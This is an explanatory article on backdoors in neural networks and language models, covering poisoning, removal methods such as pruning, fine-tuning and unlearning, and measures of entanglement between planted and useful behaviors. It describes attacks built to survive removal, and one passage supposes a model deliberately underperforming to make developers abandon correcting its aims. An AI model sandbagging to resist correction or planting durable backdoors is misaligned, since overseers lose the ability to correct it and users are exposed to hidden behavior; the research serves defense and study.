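# Harmful behaviors entangled with useful capabilities to resist removal

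## Backdoors, internal features and the methods of removal

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a visual pattern or a whole situation. On other inputs, the network behaves normally. Researchers have several ways of removing backdoors, which work best when the planted behavior is separate from the abilities users want. When the two share internal structure, which is called entanglement, an edit that damages one may also damage the other.

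Suppose a company depends on an AI model that writes and edits its software. Its security staff find that whenever an odd phrase appears in a file, the model adds a few lines of code that let an outsider in. They delete the parts of the model that respond to the phrase. The phrase stops working, but the model now writes poor code. They restore the original model and train it further on clean examples until the phrase has no effect, but its code gets worse again. Every attempt has the same result, so the company has to decide how much programming ability to give up to remove the backdoor.

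The story is invented, but the danger it begins with is current. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis from Microsoft, describes how attackers can use poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) to run code on a victim's machines. Whether an attacker can also make such a backdoor hard to remove depends on how the network implements the behavior.

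### Weights, neurons and directions

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code is an old problem with familiar remedies, such as malware scanners. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes weights as large tables of numbers. A backdoor in the weights is stored among billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell what they will do by reading them.

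The weights connect neurons, which are small units of calculation arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, outputs zero when the sum is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its activation is above zero and dormant when it is zero.

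To set a network's weights, a training program shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates for each weight how the error would change if that weight moved a little. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, leaving any weight whose gradient is zero unchanged. It repeats this process for a very large number of examples.

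Language models also contain attention heads. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention determines which input tokens most influence the next token the model produces. Each layer has multiple heads that run in parallel. A single head may have a fairly specific function, such as carrying information about which language the answer should be in.

Neural networks often represent a concept across many neurons rather than in a single one. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. A feature direction is a direction in the space that represents one such property. Researchers can measure how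 far a point lies along the direction for French, and can push the activations along it and observe how the output changes.

Networks seem to hold far more concepts than they have dimensions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares thousands of dimensions per layer with millions of distinct concepts. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colors and two neurons. Red and blue can each have their own neuron, but the third color has to share. Measuring one feature then also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This does little harm when only a few features are active at once, and any given text lacks most of the properties a text could have. The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*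 (2022), which studied very small networks and left open how far its lessons apply to real ones. If they do apply, a trigger's direction may overlap with the directions of useful features, and an edit that erases everything along it will remove a little of those features too.

Overlapping directions and shared neurons are separate matters. Shi and colleagues point out that two directions can be exactly perpendicular and still not line up with individual neurons, so a neuron may respond to both features. Deleting that neuron harms both features, while erasing one of the directions harms only one. How mixed the neurons of real language models are is still unsettled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

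### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the problem for image classifiers. Its main example is a street-sign detector for self-driving cars that recognizes signs correctly, except that it mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. An attacker who wants to plant such a backdoor needs the network to be accurate on the buyer's tests, or the buyer will reject it, and to misclassify images that contain the trigger.

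Ordinary testing does little to stop this, because a test set contains no triggers unless the tester already knows what they look like. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the firm can sell loan applicants instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves them. Applications with those digits are so rare that the bank's checks will almost certainly miss them. Microsoft describes a backdoor in a language model as a learned conditional instruction to act in a certain way when a particular phrase appears. Models with such backdoors are called sleeper agents.

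An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning its training data. Language models learn from text on the public web, which almost anyone can add to, and later from smaller sets of examples that developers often get from outside contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe a simple poisoned document that consists of the opening of a normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A few hundred of these documents can be enough to make a model produce gibberish when its prompt contains the trigger, even if the model trains on more than two hundred billion tokens.

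An outside trainer, like the bank's, has far more freedom. This attacker controls the data and the training procedure, and in the scenario that Gu and colleagues consider, may even set the weights by hand. Someone who offers a doctored model for download has the same freedom. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Most of the uploaders are individuals. Since all of these models already differ from their originals, one more alteration would be hard to spot. Poisoning a model can also be cheap. In *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Priyadarshini (2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned a model whose weights anyone may download in about an hour for under $100.

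An attacker can also edit a trained model's weights directly, without poisoned data or further training. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether a general-purpose language model can write such edits from a plain-language instruction.

How a backdoor is inserted matters for entanglement. An attacker who leaves poisoned documents on the web chooses the trigger and the behavior but has little control over which neurons and attention heads implement them. Running the training or editing the weights lets an attacker try to choose those components too.

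### Four ways to remove a behavior

Pruning means deleting neurons or weights from a trained model. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below a preset limit. This requires only clean inputs and the ability to run the model.

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small clean dataset and in small steps. It starts from the model's existing weights, so it takes a fraction of the time of the original training. Defenders hope that the backdoor will stop working as the weights shift to fit the clean examples.

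Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen material, which the defender collects in a forget set, while keeping what is in a retain set. To remove a backdoor, the defender may simply train the model on normal text paired with the trigger until it ignores the trigger, as *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) does. The defender usually has to know the trigger first.

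The remaining option is to train a replacement. The company can start from random weights and use data it trusts, or it can use distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the responses of the old one (the teacher). Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda warn in *GhostBusters* that a student can inherit its teacher's unwanted traits along with the skills, even after someone has filtered out the responses that plainly show those traits.

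A network trained from scratch inherits none of the structure that a backdoor and a useful ability shared in the old one, so entanglement can at worst force the owner to repeat the whole training. That is very expensive for a large model, and newly collected web text may contain the same poison as the old text. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defender could add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which is an option between fine-tuning alone and full retraining. With enough noise, the network would lose the backdoor and everything else, and the procedure would amount to training from scratch.

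### Spare capacity

Early backdoors were easy to remove because they tended to occupy parts of the network that normal inputs did not use. Gu and colleagues describe a design that helps to explain this. The simplest backdoor would use two separate networks, one to perform the intended task and one to detect the trigger, with a final step in which the second can override the first. But the buyer specifies the number and size of the layers, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the buyer's network instead of adding a second one.

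A large network can usually learn to misbehave on triggered inputs while losing almost no performance on clean ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. In early backdoored image classifiers, the neurons that recognized the trigger were inactive when it was absent.

A defender can find backdoor neurons without knowing the trigger if they are among the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Deleting them does little harm to the model's performance because no useful ability depends on them. Fine-tuning is less effective. A neuron that is inactive on every clean example has a gradient of zero on all of them, so clean training leaves its weights unchanged and the backdoor survives. A behavior can therefore persist through later training without being entangled with useful capabilities. In this case, it persists because the backdoor is separate from them.

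### Where entanglement comes from

An attacker who knows about pruning can keep the backdoor out of the network's spare capacity. Liu and colleagues developed this attack themselves, training a network so that the clean task and the backdoor ran on the same neurons. A defender who deletes those neurons deletes the task along with the backdoor. But neurons that are active on clean inputs also have gradients on those inputs, so fine-tuning can now change the weights that it used to miss. A backdoor that resists one method of removal may be vulnerable to another, so saying that a backdoor "resists removal" means little without naming the method.

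Ordinary training can produce the same sharing unintentionally. A backdoor that makes a model switch to French at a code word can use the model's existing ability to produce French. Connecting the trigger to the components behind that ability may take a much smaller change in the weights than building new ones. Bouger and colleagues cite evidence of such reuse, an overlap between the heads that a language-switching trigger activates and the heads that normally encode the output language. The person who poisoned the data need not know that these heads exist. Accidental entanglement can also occur without an attacker. Knowledge of how to break into a computer network draws on many of the same facts as knowledge of how to defend one, so a developer who wants to erase only the former may lose some of the latter.

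A model might also create the link between harmful behavior and useful capabilities itself. If training left it with an aim of its own and enough understanding to recognize an attempt to change that aim, it could deliberately perform worse during the attempt so that developers see its abilities fall and give up. The aim and the abilities would be linked through the model's behavior, without needing any connection in the weights, and the link could disappear once the developers stopped. This possibility is more speculative than deliberate or accidental sharing, and it would be harder to test for. An attacker has to guess in advance which removal method the defender will choose, whereas the model could respond to the method actually in use.

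## What entanglement means and how it is measured

Because resistance depends on the method, a measure of how hard a backdoor is to remove has to take account of the defender as well as the model. The removal cost of a behavior is the smallest loss of utility at which a defender with given means can bring the attack success rate down to a chosen level. Let U stand for utility and A for the attack success rate. Let M be the compromised model and E the set of models that the defender is able to turn it into. If the defender tolerates an attack success rate of at most a, then

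removal cost = U(M) − the highest U(M′) among all M′ in E with A(M′) ≤ a

Suppose a model solves 90% of ordinary programming tasks, and its owner will accept a backdoor only if it works at most 1% of the time. If the best model the owner can produce from it within that limit solves 84%, the capability lost to removal is 6 percentage points. If the owner can't produce any model that meets the limit, they have to discard the model and lose all of its capabilities.

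The training that removes a behavior sometimes improves the model, so the drop in performance can be negative. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, removed a watermark from an image classifier. A watermark is a harmless behavior planted in a model so that its owner can recognize a stolen copy. The classifier's accuracy was about 74% with the watermark and 82.5% after its removal.

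A measure of utility has to cover everything users want from the model, including its refusals. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, erased a backdoor's feature direction from a language model. The model's score on capability tests fell by only about 0.3%, but its rate of harmful responses rose by 14 points, which the capability tests alone would not have shown.

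### What the defender has to work with

Giving a defender more data, computing power or knowledge of the trigger can only add models to E, so the removal cost falls or stays the same.

Knowing the trigger can make a backdoor much easier to remove. Kim and colleagues made six backdoored versions of each of two small language models, Gemma and Qwen, and fine-tuned them on clean, general-purpose instructions. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% to 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. When they inserted the trigger into the same instructions and kept the normal answers, the rate fell to 29% and 30%. Neither kind of fine-tuning lowered the average score on capability tests.

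Those averages combine very different results. When the trigger was known, fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoors that produced an insult or a refusal, but the ones that inserted a secret key into program code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The clean examples were general instructions, while these code backdoors acted on programming requests, so the training may not have covered the relevant cases.

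The choice of clean data also affects how much utility the model keeps. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that data taken from the original training set preserved the most accuracy with every method tested. Data from outside that set sometimes removed a backdoor that the original data had left in place. Fine-tuning was especially sensitive to the choice, which is a problem for anyone who has downloaded a model without its training data.

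Computing power can partly make up for missing knowledge. Some defenses search for the trigger by calculating which change to an input pushes the model toward a suspicious answer. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied 12 defenses against 14 attacks on image classifiers. They conclude that such searches work against more types of backdoor than statistical tests do, but take more computation.

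Nobody can try every possible edit, so an experiment gives only an upper limit on how much useful capability must be lost to remove a behavior. Xiao and colleagues tested a watermark that its designers had deliberately entangled with an image classifier's main task. Pruning lowered accuracy by two points, and the watermark still worked almost every time. Their new method lowered the watermark's success rate by 91 points and accuracy by only about half a point. A defender who had tried only pruning would have badly overestimated how entangled the watermark was with the task.

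### Persistence, redundancy, dormancy and concealment

Entanglement is most easily confused with persistence through later training, which also makes a behavior hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the backdoor still worked every time. The gradients for the backdoor and the clean task were about 73 degrees apart, which the researchers count as roughly perpendicular in a deep network, so clean training barely disturbed the backdoor. They also found that pruning works well on backdoors this separate from the main task.

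Redundancy means that a model contains several copies of a behavior, so that removing one leaves the others. Each copy may be easy to remove. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a similar case, in which a model has several different backdoors. A defender who does not know the triggers tries to overwrite any existing backdoors by training in a new one. This erased about 56% of the backdoors that were alone in their model, but only 36% of those that shared it with up to three others. The added protection was weak, though. In a separate test, training models to ignore one known trigger disabled the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases.

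A behavior is dormant when it no longer appears but part of the mechanism behind it remains. Huang and colleagues cleaned a backdoored model that had transferred money whenever its input contained an internet address from a certain range. Afterward the model handled such an address normally, but a readout of its middle layers still showed traces of the trigger. The traces do not prove that the transfers could return, but they do show that a model can behave well before all of the backdoor's mechanism is gone.

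*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a hidden backdoor without detecting it. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The random number cancels out, and the program never receives the original question, for which an attacker might have planted a wrong answer. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes errors rare. The paper extends the idea to prediction tasks whose true answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. On such tasks, even an undetectable backdoor may take little computation to remove.

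### Does a clean version always exist?

There is a simple argument that nobody can make a backdoor impossible to remove. It needs three premises.

- The useful task does not require the harmful behavior. In other words, some way of answering is as good as the model's on ordinary inputs and ignores the trigger. Kim and colleagues define removal in this way: the cleaned model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and leave its other answers as they were.
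- The network is able to answer in that way. If someone poisoned a finished model by fine-tuning it, the weights from before the fine-tuning are proof. If the poison was in the training data from the start, there is no earlier clean version, but the same network trained on the same data without the poison should provide one.
- The defender can change any weight. Anyone who has the model file can overwrite every number in it.

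If all three hold, some set of weights does the useful work without the harmful behavior, and a defender with unlimited means could remove the behavior without losing any useful capability. The argument does not provide a way to find those weights. Training from scratch would produce such weights, so Goldwasser and colleagues require a useful removal method to take fewer resources than retraining.

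The premise about the useful task also depends on someone deciding what that task is, because the training data doesn't determine it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a trigger is fundamentally indistinguishable from the other features in a dataset. If every sign with a certain sticker is labeled "speed limit", the sticker predicts the label as well as the number on the sign does, and only a person who knows what signs are for can identify the sticker as a backdoor.

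For dual-use knowledge, it can be impossible to remove a harmful ability without losing some useful ability. A security engineer and an intruder might both ask a model, in the same words, how an intruder could get from a mail server to the payroll database. If their inputs are identical, no weights can make the model help one and refuse the other. Anyone who removes the harmful ability therefore loses some usefulness, even by training a new model from scratch. This minimum loss comes from the overlap between the tasks. Any further loss comes from how a particular network stores them or from a clumsy removal method, and only the part caused by the network's storage is due to entanglement.

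One of the backdoors that Kim and colleagues planted made the model refuse harmless requests when the trigger was present. The model should refuse dangerous requests, so the harmful and useful behaviors draw on the same ability. The minimum loss here is zero, since the model refused only when it should before it was poisoned. Their defenses still involved a trade-off. A method designed to protect refusals left this backdoor working up to 15.5% of the time. Fine-tuning with the known trigger cut that to about 0.5% but raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 percentage points.

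The minimum damage is harder to work out for knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) removed biology from small language models, which damaged knowledge of neighboring subjects such as medicine and chemistry more than knowledge of distant ones. Some of that damage was probably unavoidable because medicine contains a lot of biology, but the methods protected only the distant subjects, so some of it may have been avoidable.

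### A network small enough to repair by hand

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, describe a tiny network in which a planted behavior and a useful task share a neuron. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and should answer 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. Its planted behavior is to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs in normal use. The formula is

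y = σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1)

R is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It gives more than one half when the sum inside the parentheses is positive, and the network's answer is then 1, so the answer depends only on the sign of the sum.

On normal inputs the sum simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is positive exactly when the two numbers add up to more than 1. When x₂ is −1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the third, R(x₂ + 2), outputs 1. The sum is then x₁, so the answer is 1 for any x₁ above zero. The third neuron is active in both cases.

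Jia and colleagues do not discuss how to repair this network. The edits in the table are a separate calculation from their formula, assuming all normal inputs are equally likely.

| Edit | Accuracy on normal inputs | Answer when x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| Delete the third neuron | 50% | 1 |
| Delete the third neuron and change the constant from 1 to −1.5 | 87.5% | 0 |
| Replace both x₂ terms and the constant with R(x₂) − 1 | 100% | 0 |

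Deleting the third neuron leaves x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 on normal inputs. This is always positive, so the network always answers 1 and is right half the time. With x₂ at −1 the sum is x₁ + 1, which is also positive, so the network still gives the planted answer even though it can no longer do the task. Deleting any other neuron or combination of neurons also makes the network give the same answer to all normal inputs.

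The last edit in the table changes the sum to R(x₁) + R(x₂) − 1. On normal inputs, this equals the original sum. When x₂ is −1, it equals x₁ − 1, which is never positive, so the edit removes the planted answer. A defender who can only delete neurons therefore loses 50 points by removing the planted answer, one who can also adjust the constant loses 12.5 points, and one who can rewrite the weights loses none.

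Jia and colleagues instead use the network to show that a shared neuron doesn't prevent copying, even though it makes the planted answer hard to delete without harming useful behavior. They consider a thief who trains a copy on normal inputs and the original network's answers to them. On normal inputs, the copy's sum is 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, which gives the right answer about 97% of the time. When x₂ is −1, the sum is never positive, so the copy lacks the planted answer, which the thief never knew existed.

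### Measures of shared structure

In a large network nobody can calculate the removal cost exactly, so researchers also measure how similarly the network processes two groups of inputs, such as normal and triggered ones. One measure is the soft nearest neighbor loss, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, developed from earlier work. Imagine each input as a point whose position is given by the activations in one layer. Pick a point, then pick one of its neighbors at random, with closer neighbors more likely. The loss is low if the neighbor usually belongs to the same group and high if it often belongs to another. For b points, the formula is

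loss = −(1/b) Σᵢ log(Sᵢ / Nᵢ)

For each point i, Nᵢ is the sum of exp(−d²/T) over all the other points, where d is each point's distance from i. Sᵢ is the same sum over only the other points in i's group. When the groups are far apart, the ratio Sᵢ/Nᵢ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. When two equally large groups are thoroughly mixed, the ratio is about one half and the loss is about 0.69. When the number T, called the temperature, is low, only the closest points count, and raising it makes distant points matter too.

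A high value is not a sign of tampering. Frosst and colleagues found that ordinary training makes an image classifier's classes more mixed in some of the middle layers, apparently because different classes share features there. The last layer then separates them. Jia and colleagues used the measure to plant watermarks by rewarding the network during training for mixing watermarked and normal inputs.

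Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler score, which they call representation entanglement. For each layer, take the average activations w for the watermarked inputs and n for the normal ones, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. The score is the smallest absolute value found in any layer:

RE = min over layers of |w · n| / (‖w‖ ‖n‖)

The score is 0 if the two averages are perpendicular in at least one layer and 1 if they point along the same line in every layer. In one of the paper's experiments, training the network to raise this similarity increased the score from 0.19 to 0.92. However, comparing averages can be misleading, because two groups of points may have the same average and still form distinct clusters, which a defender might be able to separate.

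Neural tangent kernel theory links the score to removal. The kernel is a table of dot products between the gradients of the network's output, rather than of its error, for each pair of inputs. When the gradients for two inputs are perpendicular, a small training step on one has almost no effect on the other. Xiao and colleagues argue that, in a simple fully connected network, the overall size of the kernel entries linking watermarked and normal inputs is at least the number of such pairs times the RE score. Their proof replaces dot products with cosines, which is valid only if the average activations are not too small.

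They take a high score as a reason to expect resistance to removal, but this depends on the removal method. Zhang and colleagues' analysis shows that a backdoor is sure to survive clean training when the kernel entries linking it to the clean task are near zero. Large entries mean that clean training can change the backdoor, but their size does not show whether the change will weaken it. Zhang and colleagues also found in experiments that pruning and unlearning did worse against backdoors that overlapped more with the clean task. A high score is therefore better evidence that a backdoor will resist pruning and unlearning than that it will resist plain fine-tuning.

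A curve of behavior against utility is closer to what a defender needs to know. To draw it, the defender applies a removal method at increasing strength and plots the attack success rate against the remaining utility. The curve then shows how much utility the method loses at any attack success rate the defender will tolerate. In the two-input network, a defender who can change only the constant loses 37.5 points of accuracy by halving the rate of planted answers, and 50 points by eliminating them. Wybitul and colleagues draw similar curves for unlearning and compare models at the same level of forgetting, so that a method doesn't appear less damaging only because it removed less.

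### What the attack success rate leaves out

Researchers often calculate the attack success rate of a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence by counting exact matches to that sentence. If a model answers "We are sorry" instead of the planted "I am sorry. I can not help with that." it counts as free of the backdoor, even though it still refuses harmless requests whenever the trigger appears.

Measuring attack success by exact matching can badly distort results. One removal technique subtracts a "backdoor vector", built from the activations of the attention heads most involved in the backdoor, from one layer of the model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the technique appears to cut attack success by about 95%. But sorting the replies by whether they answer the question shows that it restores only 46% of the good answers expected without the trigger, even at the best layer. Exact matching also picks out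 the wrong layer. Layer 20 looks best by that count, but about 70% of the replies there are a slightly shorter refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produces about ten times as many good answers.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) sets three goals for cleaning a classifier: fewer triggered inputs should get the attacker's answer, triggered inputs should get the right answer, and accuracy on clean inputs should stay high. The attack success rate measures only the first goal, so a model that never answers would get the best possible score of zero.

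A test that looks only for a backdoor's original action can also miss a trigger that now sets off a different action. In about 19% of 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues, training a second backdoor into the model redirected the original trigger, so that it set off the second backdoor's action.

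## Shared neurons and the limits of pruning

Deleting the shared neuron in the two-input network ruined performance on the useful task and left the planted answer in place. Liu and colleagues found that much the same can happen in full-sized networks, but they began by rebuilding three backdoors from earlier research that deletion does remove. A face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recognizer classified each spoken digit as the next digit up if the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign detector misidentified signs that had a sticky note on them.

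### Deleting the quietest neurons

The defender in these experiments does not know the trigger. They prune only the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers search the whole input for the same small patterns), starting with the neurons that are least active on clean inputs. They stop when accuracy has fallen by about 4%. The attack success rate would be a better guide to when to stop, but they cannot measure it without the trigger.

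Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first deletes the least active neurons, which respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Next, the defender deletes neurons that only the trigger activates, and attack success collapses while accuracy holds steady. Finally, the defender begins to delete neurons that clean inputs use, and stops pruning as accuracy drops.

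The collapse came only after the defender had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. By the time the defender stopped pruning, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Success is easier for the traffic-sign backdoor than for the others because any misclassification of a sign with a note on it counts, rather than one particular wrong answer.

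### Moving the backdoor onto busy neurons

Liu and colleagues countered this defense with a pruning-aware attack, which puts the backdoor on the same neurons as the clean task. The remaining neurons were decoys. The defender would prune them first, leaving the backdoor intact. In the face recognizer, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed inactive on both clean and backdoored inputs.

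One neuron can serve both the useful task and the backdoor because its output can be any number from zero upward. A moderate activation may contribute to the useful task, while a much stronger one signals the trigger. A backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs normally activate, and would then need no neurons of its own.

Pruning now failed on all three networks. The face recognizer's accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time attack success began to fall. On the speech recognizer, accuracy and attack success fell together, and reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The traffic-sign detector lost accuracy while its backdoor kept working.

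Liu and colleagues then let the defender fine-tune the network on clean data, with or without pruning it first. They call the combination fine-pruning. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | Backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
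| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised the accuracy of the traffic-sign detector. On the face recognizer, a defender who can only delete neurons in order of activity has to lose more than 74 points of accuracy to remove the shared backdoor, while one who can also fine-tune for a few minutes loses none.

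Liu and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning can change busy neurons but misses idle ones. Their results support this only in part. It fits the traffic-sign detector, where fine-tuning alone weakened the shared backdoor far more than the ordinary one. But on the speech recognizer the shared backdoor survived slightly better, and on the face recognizer fine-tuning eliminated both, although it should have missed the ordinary one. It is also puzzling that deleting the decoys before fine-tuning lowered the shared backdoor's success rate on the speech recognizer from 52% to 0%, since deleting them should make no difference if they do nothing.

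Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might defeat their defense by finding starting weights from which clean training quickly settles on a solution that still contains the backdoor.

### Later attacks on pruning

A defender who knows the trigger can choose neurons better by comparing each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered inputs, then deleting the neurons with the largest differences first. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested this rule on image classifiers and gave the defender the actual trigger, a white square in the corner of the image. On one traffic-sign classifier, the rule completely removed an ordinary backdoor, but accuracy fell by about 8%.

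Tan and Shokri found two ways around this pruning rule. One is to turn down the signals of the backdoor's neurons, so that the differences look small and the defender deletes useful neurons instead. On the traffic-sign classifier, this made pruning reduce accuracy sharply and increase attack success, because the backdoor's signals had less to compete with. Such a backdoor does not have to share any neurons with the main task, so the failure of a pruning rule is weak evidence of entanglement.

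The other method comes closer to actually sharing neurons. During training, a second network predicts from the classifier's activations whether the trigger is present, and the classifier is penalized whenever the prediction is correct. Clean and triggered inputs therefore come to produce similar activations. Tan and Shokri did this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Pruning did not completely remove the backdoor until accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

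That result comes from a single model, and some ordinary backdoors were also hard to prune without losing accuracy. In another traffic-sign classifier, which had no protection against pruning, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone. The rule failed on two of the four ordinary models, and Tan and Shokri left both out of their comparison. The accuracy lost to pruning evidently depends on the network and its task as well as on the attacker's efforts.

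Making clean and triggered inputs produce similar activations can also undermine retraining. A defender who has the poisoned dataset can look for examples that produce unusual activations, discard them, and train a new network on the rest. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.5%. When the activations were too similar to separate, enough poisoned examples stayed in the data that the new network's backdoor worked 97.3% of the time.

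Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited a network's weights directly to try to make backdoors that resist both pruning and fine-tuning. Their backdoors avoid pattern detectors that are inactive on clean inputs, because a defender would prune those. In later layers, which this kind of pruning leaves alone, the backdoors use neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, so that fine-tuning produces no gradient to change them.

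These handmade backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time after fine-pruning had lowered accuracy by 5%. But fine-pruning was also a weak defense on these networks against ordinary poisoned models, whose backdoors nobody had designed to resist it. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary backdoors survived better than the handmade ones, with success rates of 93% to 98%. The handmade backdoors did better only on a network that reads house numbers, where they worked 96% and 89% of the time, compared with 69% and 80% for the ordinary ones.

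Hong and colleagues conclude that no defense can catch every backdoor of this kind, just as no tool can find all the malicious code in a compiled program. But they accept that fine-tuning will always succeed if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training from scratch.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some models have weaknesses that behave like backdoors although their training data was clean. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 of these "natural backdoors" in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Each is a fixed way of altering inputs that makes a model give the same wrong answer for most of them. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign about 94% of test images to a single wrong class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting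 the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of the reviews tested.

The main cause seems to be the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three models and tried them on models with a different design but the same training data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. The models had apparently learned the same superficial patterns, which also help them classify normal images.

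If harmful and useful behaviors share neurons, there are no idle neurons to delete, and fine-pruning should do little. Tao and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 classifiers, keeping the loss of accuracy under 2%. Trigger patches worked as well as before, and style changes to the whole image worked only slightly less well. Because the researchers searched for new triggers on each pruned model, their test shows that pruned models still have weaknesses of this type, but not whether any particular trigger survived.

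Retraining worked better. When Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to classify images correctly despite the patches they had found, the success rate of newly generated patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Even a weakness that arose from normal learning was therefore largely separable from the useful task. Triggers that blend in half of another picture still worked every time, though the correct label for such a blended picture is debatable.

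A planted backdoor can also end up on highly active neurons without special effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data but leaves their labels correct. Deleting the least active neurons until accuracy had fallen by 4 points left attack success unchanged in three of the tests and lowered it by at most 28 points in the rest.

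The paper's explanation is that this attacker never edits the weights directly, so the trigger detector has to form from neurons that clean inputs already use. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the early backdoors also came from poisoned data and still used spare neurons. The correct labels may explain the difference. The paper also predicts that fine-tuning would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor, but it did not test this, and the results on the face recognizer give reason to doubt it.

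### Harm that appears only after pruning

Pruning can activate a harmful behavior instead of removing it. People often prune language models to save memory, using methods that score each weight's importance and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until someone does this. The attacker puts the harmful behavior in weights that pruning will probably keep, and a correction that cancels it in weights that pruning will probably delete. Removing the correction activates the behavior, so the prompt does not have to contain a trigger.

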